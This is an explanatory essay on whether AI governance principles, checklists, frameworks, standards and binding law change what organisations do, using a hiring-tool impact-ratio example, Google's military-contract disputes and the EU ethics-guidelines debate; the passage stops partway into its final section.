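# Which formats of AI governance guidance change what organisations do

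## The four formats and what counts as change

AI governance guidance is the body of advice, standards and law that tells organisations how to build and use artificial intelligence. Governments write much of it, and standards bodies, industry groups and companies write the rest. Some of it addresses developers, who build AI systems, and some addresses deployers, who use them in their own operations, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or an employer that buys software to sort CVs. The documents cover much the same subjects (fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability), but their formats range from a one-page statement of values to a statute with penalties.

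Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much the format matters. Some hold that voluntary guidance works. Others trust only law and see much voluntary guidance as ethics washing, which means using ethical language to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct to match. Still others think a firm's incentives decide what it does, whatever the format. Testing any of these views requires defining the formats and what counts as a change.

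### The formats

Principles are short, general statements of values with no prescribed steps. A typical example is the Australian Government's AI Ethics Principles, which cover fairness, transparency and accountability, among other things. A checklist is a list of specific actions or questions that someone completes at a set point in the work, usually before a launch.

A framework is a structured, voluntary process for finding and managing risks, which each organisation fills in for itself. The best-known one for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as voluntary and non-binding. Management-system standards are similar to frameworks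 but can be audited. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its process, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. This certification covers the process and does not show that any particular AI system is fair or safe.

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with penalties.

| Format | Detail | Who checks | What follows from ignoring it |
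|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Values, no steps | Nobody in particular; sometimes journalists, campaigners or staff | Embarrassment, if anyone notices |
| Checklist | Specific actions or questions | The person filling it in, or a colleague | Whatever the organisation's own rules provide |
| Framework | A whole process, whose contents the organisation chooses | The organisation itself | Nothing directly |
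| Certifiable standard | Requirements for running such a process | An outside auditor, whom the organisation pays | Loss of the certificate, and of customers who insist on one |
| Binding rule | Anything from one vague sentence to exact arithmetic | Regulators, courts, people who sue | Fines, court orders, compensation |

More detailed guidance is not necessarily more binding. The American law against job discrimination, for example, is vaguer than most checklists. The same content can also appear in more than one format. The software vendor Airia has turned the NIST framework into a set of checklists.

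### One hiring tool, four instructions

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants get an interview. Five hundred men and five hundred women apply, and the tool passes 200 of the men (40%) and 140 of the women (28%). The usual measure of the gap is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For the women here, it is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements the city's hiring-audit law, defines the ratio the same way.

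Under the principle "be fair", the employer may decide that the tool is fair because it never receives an applicant's sex, or that it is unfair because the rates differ. Both are honest readings, and neither requires anyone to calculate the 0.70.

A checklist item gets closer. Airia's *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* includes an item that has the user confirm that someone tested for bias on the populations the system affects, and not just on a generic benchmark. An employer who takes this seriously will run the test and find the 0.70. But a tick records only that the test happened, so the employer could tick the box and carry on. If the item read "impact ratio at least 0.80 for every group; otherwise stop and tell the head of recruitment", the 0.70 would require the employer to act.

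Under the NIST framework, the employer would start with Map and record that the tool may disadvantage women. The next step, described in NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the companion playbook, is to choose metrics for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and document any risks the organisation will not or cannot measure. The last step is Manage, which *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the American privacy group EPIC, describes as the active steps an organisation takes to mitigate risks. No one outside the firm sets the threshold at any point. An employer could enter 0.70 in its risk register, judge the risk tolerable, record its reasons and still have followed the process. An ISO auditor would look for the entry, the person responsible and the date of the next review, but would not supply a threshold either. The NIST framework is also under revision. In July 2025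 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

The legal duty is different in kind. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers practices that look neutral but screen out one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that polices job discrimination, gives the statute's test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Under guidelines that date from 1978, the EEOC (2024) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold; it would have needed to pass 160 women instead of 140 to meet it.

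The employer then has fairly specific duties. It must validate the tool, for example by showing with data that high scorers go on to do the job better, and look for an equally valid method that excludes fewer women. It must also keep records of the tool's effects by sex and race. If it cannot justify the tool and someone sues, a court can order it to stop using the tool and pay lost wages.

The four-fifths figure is only a rule of thumb, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) makes that point in its title. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps can be unlawful, and larger ones may mean nothing when numbers are small. If the tool were tested on 50 men and 50 women instead of 500 of each, and passed 20 men and 14 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in five. With 500 of each, chance would do so less than once in ten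 thousand tries. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents that made hiring decisions about invented candidates, and found a ratio below 0.80 in one of 34 comparisons. The paper treats that ratio, 0.774, as a screening statistic because 24 hand-picked, invented profiles are not a population. The four-fifths rule also ignores sampling error, so a test that small can easily produce a ratio below the threshold by chance. Pooling results across positions can also mislead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of a hiring vendor's data, found pooled ratios above 0.8 for every racial group, but argues that a vendor serving many employers should check each position separately.

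The federal part of this duty weakened in 2026. In June the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, arguing that they push employers to discriminate by race. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that the practice directly caused the gap and name an alternative that works equally well and produces a smaller gap. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

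The statute still applies, so once a plaintiff shows that a tool causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the tool is job-related and necessary to the business. Husch Blackwell's law firm alert, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and that private plaintiffs and states can still sue. New Jersey has moved the other way, with rules in force since December 2025 that make employers answerable for automated tools they buy from vendors (Boudjalis, 2026, *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*). The employer with a ratio of 0.70 has much less to fear from the federal government than it did in 2024, although the statute is the same. Any study of whether law changes conduct therefore has to account for who was enforcing it at the time.

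### Four levels of change

"Did the guidance work?" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question.

The weakest kind of change is awareness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who build AI in companies. It defines awareness as recognising that responsible AI concerns exist and matter, whether or not dealing with them is part of one's job. At the hiring company, recruiters would know that screening software can favour men. The review finds that awareness has clearly grown. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and later studies seldom do. The review also warns that awareness does not bring skill or training with it.

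The next kind of change is formal adoption, in which a company publishes a policy, signs up to a framework, appoints a responsible-AI officer or obtains a certificate. Uptake figures, the share of organisations that say or show they have adopted something, measure only this.

A change in routine is a deeper kind of change. For example, an analyst now calculates the impact ratio every month, and a named manager has to respond when it drops. Deng and colleagues report more changes of this kind since 2023, including teams with dedicated procedures for fairness testing and firms that count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

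The last kind of change is in systems or outcomes, such as when the company retrains or drops the tool, or different people get interviews. Under a useful test in Airia's checklists, a measurement is real rather than "theater" if it has ever changed a decision to go ahead. Outcome numbers alone don't prove success or failure. The employer could raise its ratio to 0.80 by passing only 35% of men, without interviewing one more woman. It could also validate the tool properly, find no better alternative and lawfully keep it, with the ratio still at 0.70.

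An organisation can change at one level without changing at another. Most often, it adopts a policy formally but doesn't change its daily routines, which organisational researchers call decoupling. (This is closely related to symbolic compliance, where a firm adopts the offices and documents that a law calls for without changing its conduct.) Deng and colleagues describe decoupling in finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination and privacy law already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal commitment, but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. In that position, the hiring company would not know that its ratio was 0.70, even with an excellent policy.

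Selection effects cause the opposite error by making guidance look effective when it did nothing. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, half are well run, with an average impact ratio of 0.90, and half are badly run, with an average of 0.70. Forty of the well-run firms and ten of the badly run ones adopt a new framework, but no firm changes anything. Adopters average 0.86 and the rest 0.74. An accurate survey would show markedly fairer hiring at firms using the framework, but only because well-run firms were more likely to adopt it.

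### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys that ask people about their own organisations are good for measuring awareness and claimed adoption across many firms. They are poor at measuring deeper change, since respondents may flatter their employer or not know the answer. Comparing surveys over time is also hard. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which more practitioners called fairness an important concern than in a 2019 one, but the two surveys had different samples and designs.

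Interviews are better at explaining why something happened. Researchers also tend to discover decoupling through interviews, because people will tell them that nobody reads the policy. Interviews cannot show how common decoupling is, because few people agree to talk, and those who do are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

In audits of public documents, researchers check what firms have posted against what a rule or pledge calls for. These audits show whether a firm published something without relying on anyone's memory or candour. They provide little evidence of what happens inside the firm, and a missing document is ambiguous because the firm may have broken the rule or the rule may not have applied to it.

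Before-and-after comparisons can show change over time. One study in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people avoids errors from comparing different groups. But much else changed in AI over those years, and the design cannot separate the effect of any guidance from the effects of other developments.

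Randomised experiments deal with both problems. Chance decides who receives the checklist, so better-run teams cannot sort themselves into one group, and outside events affect both groups alike. But experiments are less realistic, because it is easy to randomise an hour-long task and very hard to randomise whole companies for two years. They therefore tend to test whether guidance changes an individual's decision, which is a smaller question than whether it changes a firm.

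Research on AI practice relies heavily on methods that record what people say. Deng and colleagues collected 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Some studies used more than one method.

This lopsidedness comes partly from the selection criteria. The review includes only studies that engaged practitioners directly, which excludes audits of published documents and tests of deployed systems. The criteria do not explain the shortage of experiments, because an experiment on practitioners would have qualified. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have papers of their own that met the criteria, which could affect how they report progress inside technology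 companies.

The reviewed papers cover a narrow range of countries. Only nine of the 161 include anyone from Asia, and the review gives conflicting figures for American participants (130 papers in one passage, about 38% in another). A 2023 study, one of the few direct comparisons, found Chinese practitioners more optimistic than American ones. The Chinese practitioners saw big data as a way to narrow income gaps between regions, while the Americans worried about racial and gender inequality, so guidance that works on one group may well not work on the other.

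The review also has little on generative AI, at least partly because of when the research was done. About a third of the papers came out before 2023, and ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. Papers also appear well after their fieldwork. The study that returned to its 26 interviewees in 2023 was published in 2025. A few recent papers cover large language models, including one on designers who turn users' reactions to a model into feedback for engineers. But the search stopped in August 2025, so the review contains almost nothing on how firms govern AI agents.

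## The case for voluntary guidance

Defenders of voluntary guidance argue that it helps people inside a company who already want to act well, or who would if reminded, though they mostly accept that it cannot force the company to do anything. Each format helps these people in a different way.

### Principles

Principles are the least specific format and attract the most criticism. In 2022 Luke Munn called AI ethics useless, arguing partly that its principles are too vague to apply and that nobody enforces them. The philosopher Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) answered that some of this vagueness is deliberate and useful, because values such as fairness have several reasonable measures that conflict.

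Suppose a lender uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group 30 of every 100 applicants will default, and in another group 10 of every 100 will. In both groups the software catches 80% of the future defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of the people who would have repaid. It therefore flags 31 people in the first group, of whom 24 (77%) would default, and 17 in the second, of whom 8 (47%) would. Unless its predictions become perfect, the lender can make flags equally reliable for both groups only by accepting different error rates. Nobody drafting a principle can settle which kind of fairness should take priority in every bank, police force and hospital. Lundgren proposes stating the value in the principle and adding a detailed requirement that developers choose a measure, test against it and tell people what they chose.

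Some guidelines already work this way. The set that Lundgren quotes most has more than 70 requirements under seven principles. One requirement is to balance explainability against performance, with a note that explainability matters more in policing than in healthcare. Lundgren co-wrote that set, so it is better evidence of what guidelines can look like than of what companies usually publish.

Lundgren concedes that guidelines have no means of enforcement on their own, but sees enforcement as a job for regulation or for standards that firms certify themselves against. One of Lundgren's examples is the CE mark, with which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU health, safety and environmental standards. It is an awkward example in a case for voluntary guidance, because EU law requires the mark on the products it covers.

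Even without enforcement, principles can offer a shared vocabulary. A survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which Lundgren cites, found transparency in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. An engineer who calls something "a transparency problem" can expect colleagues to recognise the kind of objection, even at a new employer.

Defenders also point to medicine, where principles seem to have changed how doctors think. Doctors used to assume that they knew best, but medical schools now teach respect for patient autonomy, a principle as vague as any in AI ethics. Informed consent rules enforce it, but a doctor who does not believe in autonomy may just collect the signature without making sure the patient has understood the options. On this argument, principles make later rules work better because people follow the spirit of a rule when they already accept its purpose. However,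 medicine has advantages that AI lacks. Hospitals have review boards that turn principles into procedures, and doctors broadly share one aim, whereas AI developers work on everything from advertising to weapons.

Principles can also shape later law. Lundgren gives the example of a discussion document from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which became the starting point for several technical standards that lawmakers can build on. In 2019, governments adopted the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. The OECD recommendation that contains the principles also defines an "AI system". NIST adapted that definition for its framework, and EU legislators closely followed the OECD's 2023 revision of it in the AI Act.

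The OECD's definition of AI influenced a binding rule, the EU AI Act, but a definition only settles which systems a law covers. It is harder to show that the OECD's values shaped the Act's duties, since the EU might well have required transparency and human oversight anyway.

### Google and Project Maven

A bolder claim is that staff can use a company's principles to challenge their own managers. If the company has publicly promised not to do a certain kind of work, an employee who objects to such a project can ask managers to keep that promise, rather than relying on personal opinion alone. Google is an unusually well-documented test of this claim.

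In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April, and a dozen resigned, according to Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. In the letter, reprinted in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), they asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology. Google had no AI principles at the time, and the letter quotes the company's general values about never jeopardising users' trust.

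The staff got much of what they had asked for. Google said it would not renew the contract, and about a week later it published its AI Principles, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. Pichai called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", in a post quoted by Digital Trends. Unusually, Google's *AI Principles* included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", among them weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The list was narrower than the policy the staff had wanted. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google would also proceed with other technologies that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

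The staff had therefore won on Maven before the principles existed, so the principles have to be judged by what happened afterwards. Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Turner (2026), a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, credits the principles for that in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google cited them at the time, but it also said that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. In December 2022, with the weapons pledge still in place, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web.

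In February 2025, a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency, Google removed its pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google needed nobody's permission to replace them with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). They also cited global competition for leadership in AI.

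The next dispute came a year later, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Close to 600 Google employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against such a deal, but Google made one anyway. Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

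Turner had tried to use the principles directly, asking colleagues in an internal channel how they could make sure that "our AI Principles hold firm" and later drafting 25 pages of contract terms and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed the draft to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a decision. By then the principles no longer mentioned weapons. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis had nevertheless said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". This is one side's account, and Google did not answer Nolan's request for comment. Turner left in June 2026. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over Google's military contracts, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

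Staff won on Maven before Google had made its written promise, so the promise can't explain that win. Its absence may not fully explain their loss in 2026 either, because a lot else had changed by then. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power, and a former employee told Nolan that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that people could use to organise. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

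Some of the evidence favours the defenders of voluntary guidance. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. Google also withdrew from a Pentagon drone contract, which Turner takes as a sign that its internal ethics review can sometimes stop a project. And a company has little reason to delete a promise that places no burden on it. But I think it would be too generous to credit the words alone, because the officials remembered a protest and the review is a procedure carried out by people.

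 The words alone did not hold Google to anything once its managers wanted to change them.

### Checklists

The usual argument for checklists comes from medicine, and its best-known advocate is the surgeon Atul Gawande. In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), he argues that people often fail at things they know how to do because they leave out a step on a busy day. One of the book's main examples is a list that Peter Pronovost, a critical-care doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital, wrote in 2001 for inserting a tube into a large vein. Its five steps included washing hands and covering the patient with sterile drapes. Every doctor knew the steps, yet nurses who watched for a month saw doctors skip at least one with more than a third of patients.

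The hospital then authorised nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step. Previously, a nurse who objected was questioning a superior's competence, but with the list and the hospital's backing, the nurse only had to point to the missing item.

Both parts of the argument apply to AI. Before a launch, a team should test the system on the groups it will affect, record where the training data came from and make sure that somebody can switch the system off. These steps are easy to understand, but a team can easily skip them when the launch is close. A junior tester who notices a gap may also be the only person who wants to delay.

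Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They concluded that such checklists could turn ad hoc efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals who push for fairness on their own. They also warned that teams may misuse checklists that do not reflect practitioners' needs. What practitioners thought a checklist could do for them is a reason to expect an effect, but the study did not measure one.

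Writing a list that fits is difficult. Lundgren doubts that anyone can always write one that non-experts understand and that applies in every relevant context. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, they note that general-purpose resources can be too unspecific to use. Letting teams adapt the list helps, but it also lets them remove the awkward items. The tester's authority also depends on management, because an unticked box stops a launch only if someone senior has said beforehand that it will.

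### Frameworks

The theory behind frameworks comes from research on regulation. Technology-based regulation tells firms which equipment or method to use, while performance-based regulation sets a result they must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed a less-studied option, in which firms must plan how to meet a public goal but can choose the means. For the employer with the hiring tool, a technology rule might prescribe a particular test, and a performance rule might require an impact ratio of at least 0.80. A management rule would require the employer to plan, check and revise, much as it would do voluntarily under the NIST framework.

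In food safety, one of the fields they studied, a plant that cooks chicken, for example, identifies undercooking as a hazard, sets a minimum temperature, records the temperature of each batch and decides in advance what to do with a batch that falls short. A bakery would follow the same steps but produce a different plan.

The argument is that a plant's managers know its ovens better than any inspector does, so they can find hazards the inspector would miss and fix them more cheaply. Management-based rules make most sense when firms differ too much for one prescribed method to suit them all, and when the regulator cannot easily measure the result. AI seems to fit both conditions. A hospital and a bank can use the same language model and face quite different risks, and nobody has a direct way to measure the harm chatbots cause.

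The approach also suits technology that changes quickly. A rule that names a technique can be out of date before it takes effect. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. An instruction to look for new risks and revise the plan still applies after the technology changes, although it only helps if the firm follows it.

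However, Coglianese and Lazer were writing about regulation, and a voluntary framework involves planning without a regulator. They concluded that management-based regulation needs a far more complex intertwining of the public and private sectors than other kinds, because regulators must intervene at several stages and "good management" is ambiguous. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (2006), Coglianese and Nash discuss strategies that either require or encourage firms to plan. They judge that these strategies can yield positive results, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them society's main approach to environmental protection.

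The current example for AI is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), published in February. It gives companies practical advice on carrying out the OECD's AI Principles and its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, so it also shows general principles leading to something more specific. It builds on the OECD's standard due diligence process for business. Under this process, a company writes responsible conduct into its policies, looks for harms connected with its work, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports on them and helps to repair damage it has caused. The process extends to business partners, so an employer that buys hiring software would ask the vendor how the tool performs for women, and the vendor would ask what employers do with it.

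The guidance is voluntary for companies, but governments that adhere to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must run contact points that hear complaints. These offices can mediate and publish statements but cannot fine anyone. Australia's contact point, AusNCP, described plans in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) for an online tool to help companies compare national frameworks with the guidance, which would save work for multinationals that deal with several frameworks. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU AI Act and European supply-chain laws impose binding due diligence duties that also apply to certain AI risks, so companies that follow the guidance early may find those duties easier to meet.

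OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, calls the guidance useful but disappointing because it fails to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment. That omission should matter little if firms know their own risks best. But a company that knows its own product may still not look for harms to outsiders, and if firms tend to overlook those harms, the omission matters a good deal.

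### What should happen if the mechanisms work

If principles work by giving staff something to cite, employees should use them in disputes and sometimes win. They should win more often with a specific promise, such as a ban on weapons, than with a general one, and less often after the company deletes that promise. If principles work through professional culture, people who have absorbed them should notice problems that no rule covers. If they work by shaping later law, statutes should adopt their duties as well as their definitions.

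Checklists should help people remember known steps, but they should help much less with difficult judgements, such as which measure of fairness to use. They should also delay some launches, at least occasionally because a junior person objected. If a company's checklists always come back fully ticked, either its teams are unusually careful or they are ticking items without doing the checks.

If voluntary frameworks work, risk registers should differ between companies, because their risks differ, and should change when a company changes its models. Near-identical registers would suggest copying. The plans should lead to spending, redesigns or cancelled projects. After adoption, conduct should improve more than it does at similar firms that did not adopt a framework. Comparing the two groups guards against a selection effect. Firms that choose to plan should also improve about as much as firms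 legally required to plan. If only the firms required to plan improve, the theory of management-based regulation may be right while the case for voluntary frameworks is wrong.

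## The ethics-washing critique and the case for law

Critics use "ethics washing" for several different accusations against voluntary guidance. Some say that companies promote ethics to delay regulation, or weaken official guidelines while helping to write them. Others say that principles make no difference to what engineers build, or cannot work in AI because the field lacks the institutions that medicine has. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because a company's motives for publishing principles do not show whether its staff will take them seriously or its products will change.

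### Ethics as a way to delay law

Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that policymakers were turning to ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. Wagner gave the example of a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who kept stressing at a conference how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, and restating its rights in a guideline can make them look optional. This evidence is slight, because both examples show people talking about ethics where the law already applied, and neither shows that anyone delayed a new law.

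Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame's essay in The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), argues that technology companies oppose bans but can accept either no regulation or mild rules that require technical adjustments, and that talk of "ethical AI" favours the outcomes they can accept. For example, when San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias rather than a ban.

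The essay's best-documented episode involves the Partnership on AI, a group founded by five large technology companies. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of software to score defendants awaiting trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such scores altogether, but the draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After they objected, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. Ito complained to an investor that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say".

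The emails are good evidence that the statement was softer than some academic members wanted, but weaker evidence that companies were protecting their business, because none of the Partnership's major firms sold such software. Ochigame thinks this made the concession easy, but for the same reason the firms had little to gain directly from the softer wording. Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, agreed in a private meeting that promoting AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, and said their original intentions had been nobler. If they were telling the truth, ethics work can help companies avoid regulation without anyone planning it.

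To show that ethics work delayed a law, critics would have to estimate when the law would otherwise have arrived. There is one fairly clear case of a short delay. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reported that in November 2018 an expert group advising the Commission suspended its discussion of AI legislation for fear of missing the deadline for its ethics guidelines. The discussion was still on hold when the guidelines came out in April 2019. But the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the guidelines did not permanently prevent binding rules.

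Governments may also have their own reasons to prefer ethics to law. *Fugazi regulation for AI* offers an economic model in which a state that wants both innovation and less uncertainty rationally settles for vague, unenforceable principles. So lobbying is only one possible explanation when companies publish principles and no law follows.

### The EU's missing red lines

The same expert group is the main example of industry softening guidance from inside. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 representatives of companies and their lobby groups among its 52 members, along with four ethics experts and ten consumer protection and civil rights organisations. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, says that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They proposed research on autonomous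 weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification and AI systems that operate in disguise.

Metzinger says industry members then pushed to remove the term. *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*, a Wired article, reports that the draft published in December 2018 presented the uses as "critical concerns". The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

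Other members support parts of this account. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group DigitalEurope, had got the term removed. The digital rights group Access Now, also a member, complained of industry dominance, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. Bonefeld-Dahl told Wired that the group's work had been balanced. Metzinger, Pachl and Access Now all wanted a stricter text, so they are not neutral witnesses. Published documents can't settle the matter, because the red lines were removed before the first public draft.

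Industry was not behind every cut. A passage on long-term risks, such as AI systems that develop their own consciousness, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group. Floridi (2019) listed "ethics lobbying" among five risks in digital ethics. Metzinger, who called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", also called them the best in the world on the subject, in an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

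Several of the red lines later reappeared in the AI Act. The Act bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It exempts military systems, so autonomous weapons remain outside it. Companies lobbied hard over the Act too, at every stage according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023). The softer guidelines did not determine what the law contained, but they were all Europe had on these uses for some time. The Act's bans took effect only in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines came out.

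### What medicine has and AI lacks

A different criticism would hold even if every company were sincere. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI ethics took its principles from medical ethics without the institutions that make them work in medicine.

A doctor has a duty to the patient, but a developer who builds credit-scoring software for a bank has duties to an employer, which has duties to its shareholders. Nobody in that chain has to put the loan applicant first. A doctor who neglects a patient can lose the licence to practise, whereas professional bodies for software engineers can at most expel a member, who can go on working. Medicine also turned its worst failures into specific rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers have no comparable history, and they come from many disciplines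 with different norms.

Mittelstadt argues mostly by comparison, but he also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes. It found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. That supports the word "alone" in the title, but it does not show that principles are worthless.

If Mittelstadt is right, AI principles should work better in hospitals, where staff already have professional duties, than in advertising. There is some reason to doubt this. The decoupling that Deng and colleagues describe in healthcare and finance suggests that a sector's legal accountability does not automatically reach its AI teams.

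Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for police. Developers would then have a licence to lose. But Mittelstadt also points out that problems in AI systems can rarely be traced to one person, so it would be hard to decide whose licence to revoke. Rules that apply to the organisation avoid that difficulty.

### Are principles useless?

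Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further, saying that principles fail to reduce the harms of AI in any meaningful sense. This accusation is the easiest to test because it is about what people do, not why they do it. Munn cites an experiment in which researchers told software developers and students to consider their profession's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone interviewed said ethics was important but answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account.

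Five companies is a small sample, and reading a code once is different from working for years under managers who enforce it. The evidence supports the claim that a document by itself changes little, but not a verdict on all principles. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics.

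Munn adds that principles do harm by drawing money and expertise away from better work. That follows only if companies would otherwise have spent the money on that work. Some of the alternatives Munn prefers are also voluntary, such as standard documents that describe how a dataset was collected and what it should be used for. These resemble checklists, so Munn's case is against principles, not voluntary guidance in general, although Munn wants lawsuits, fines and bans to back the documents.

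Attacks on ethics washing can also turn into a dismissal of ethics itself, which Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls "ethics bashing". These critics mistakenly treat moral philosophy as a communications strategy or an alternative to politics. Bietti sees it as a way to work out which policies are better, and lawmakers need that too. A legislature that tells lenders to be fair must still choose between requiring equal error rates and requiring equally reliable predictions, or leave the choice to a court. The red lines also began as moral arguments about what governments should not do to people. Bietti does not claim that any of this defends corporate principles against the charge of ethics washing, and it does not.

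### Why a cheap promise tells outsiders little

Mittelstadt notes that signing a code without enforceable obligations places no burden on developers and can immediately improve their reputation. This is a problem for buyers and regulators.

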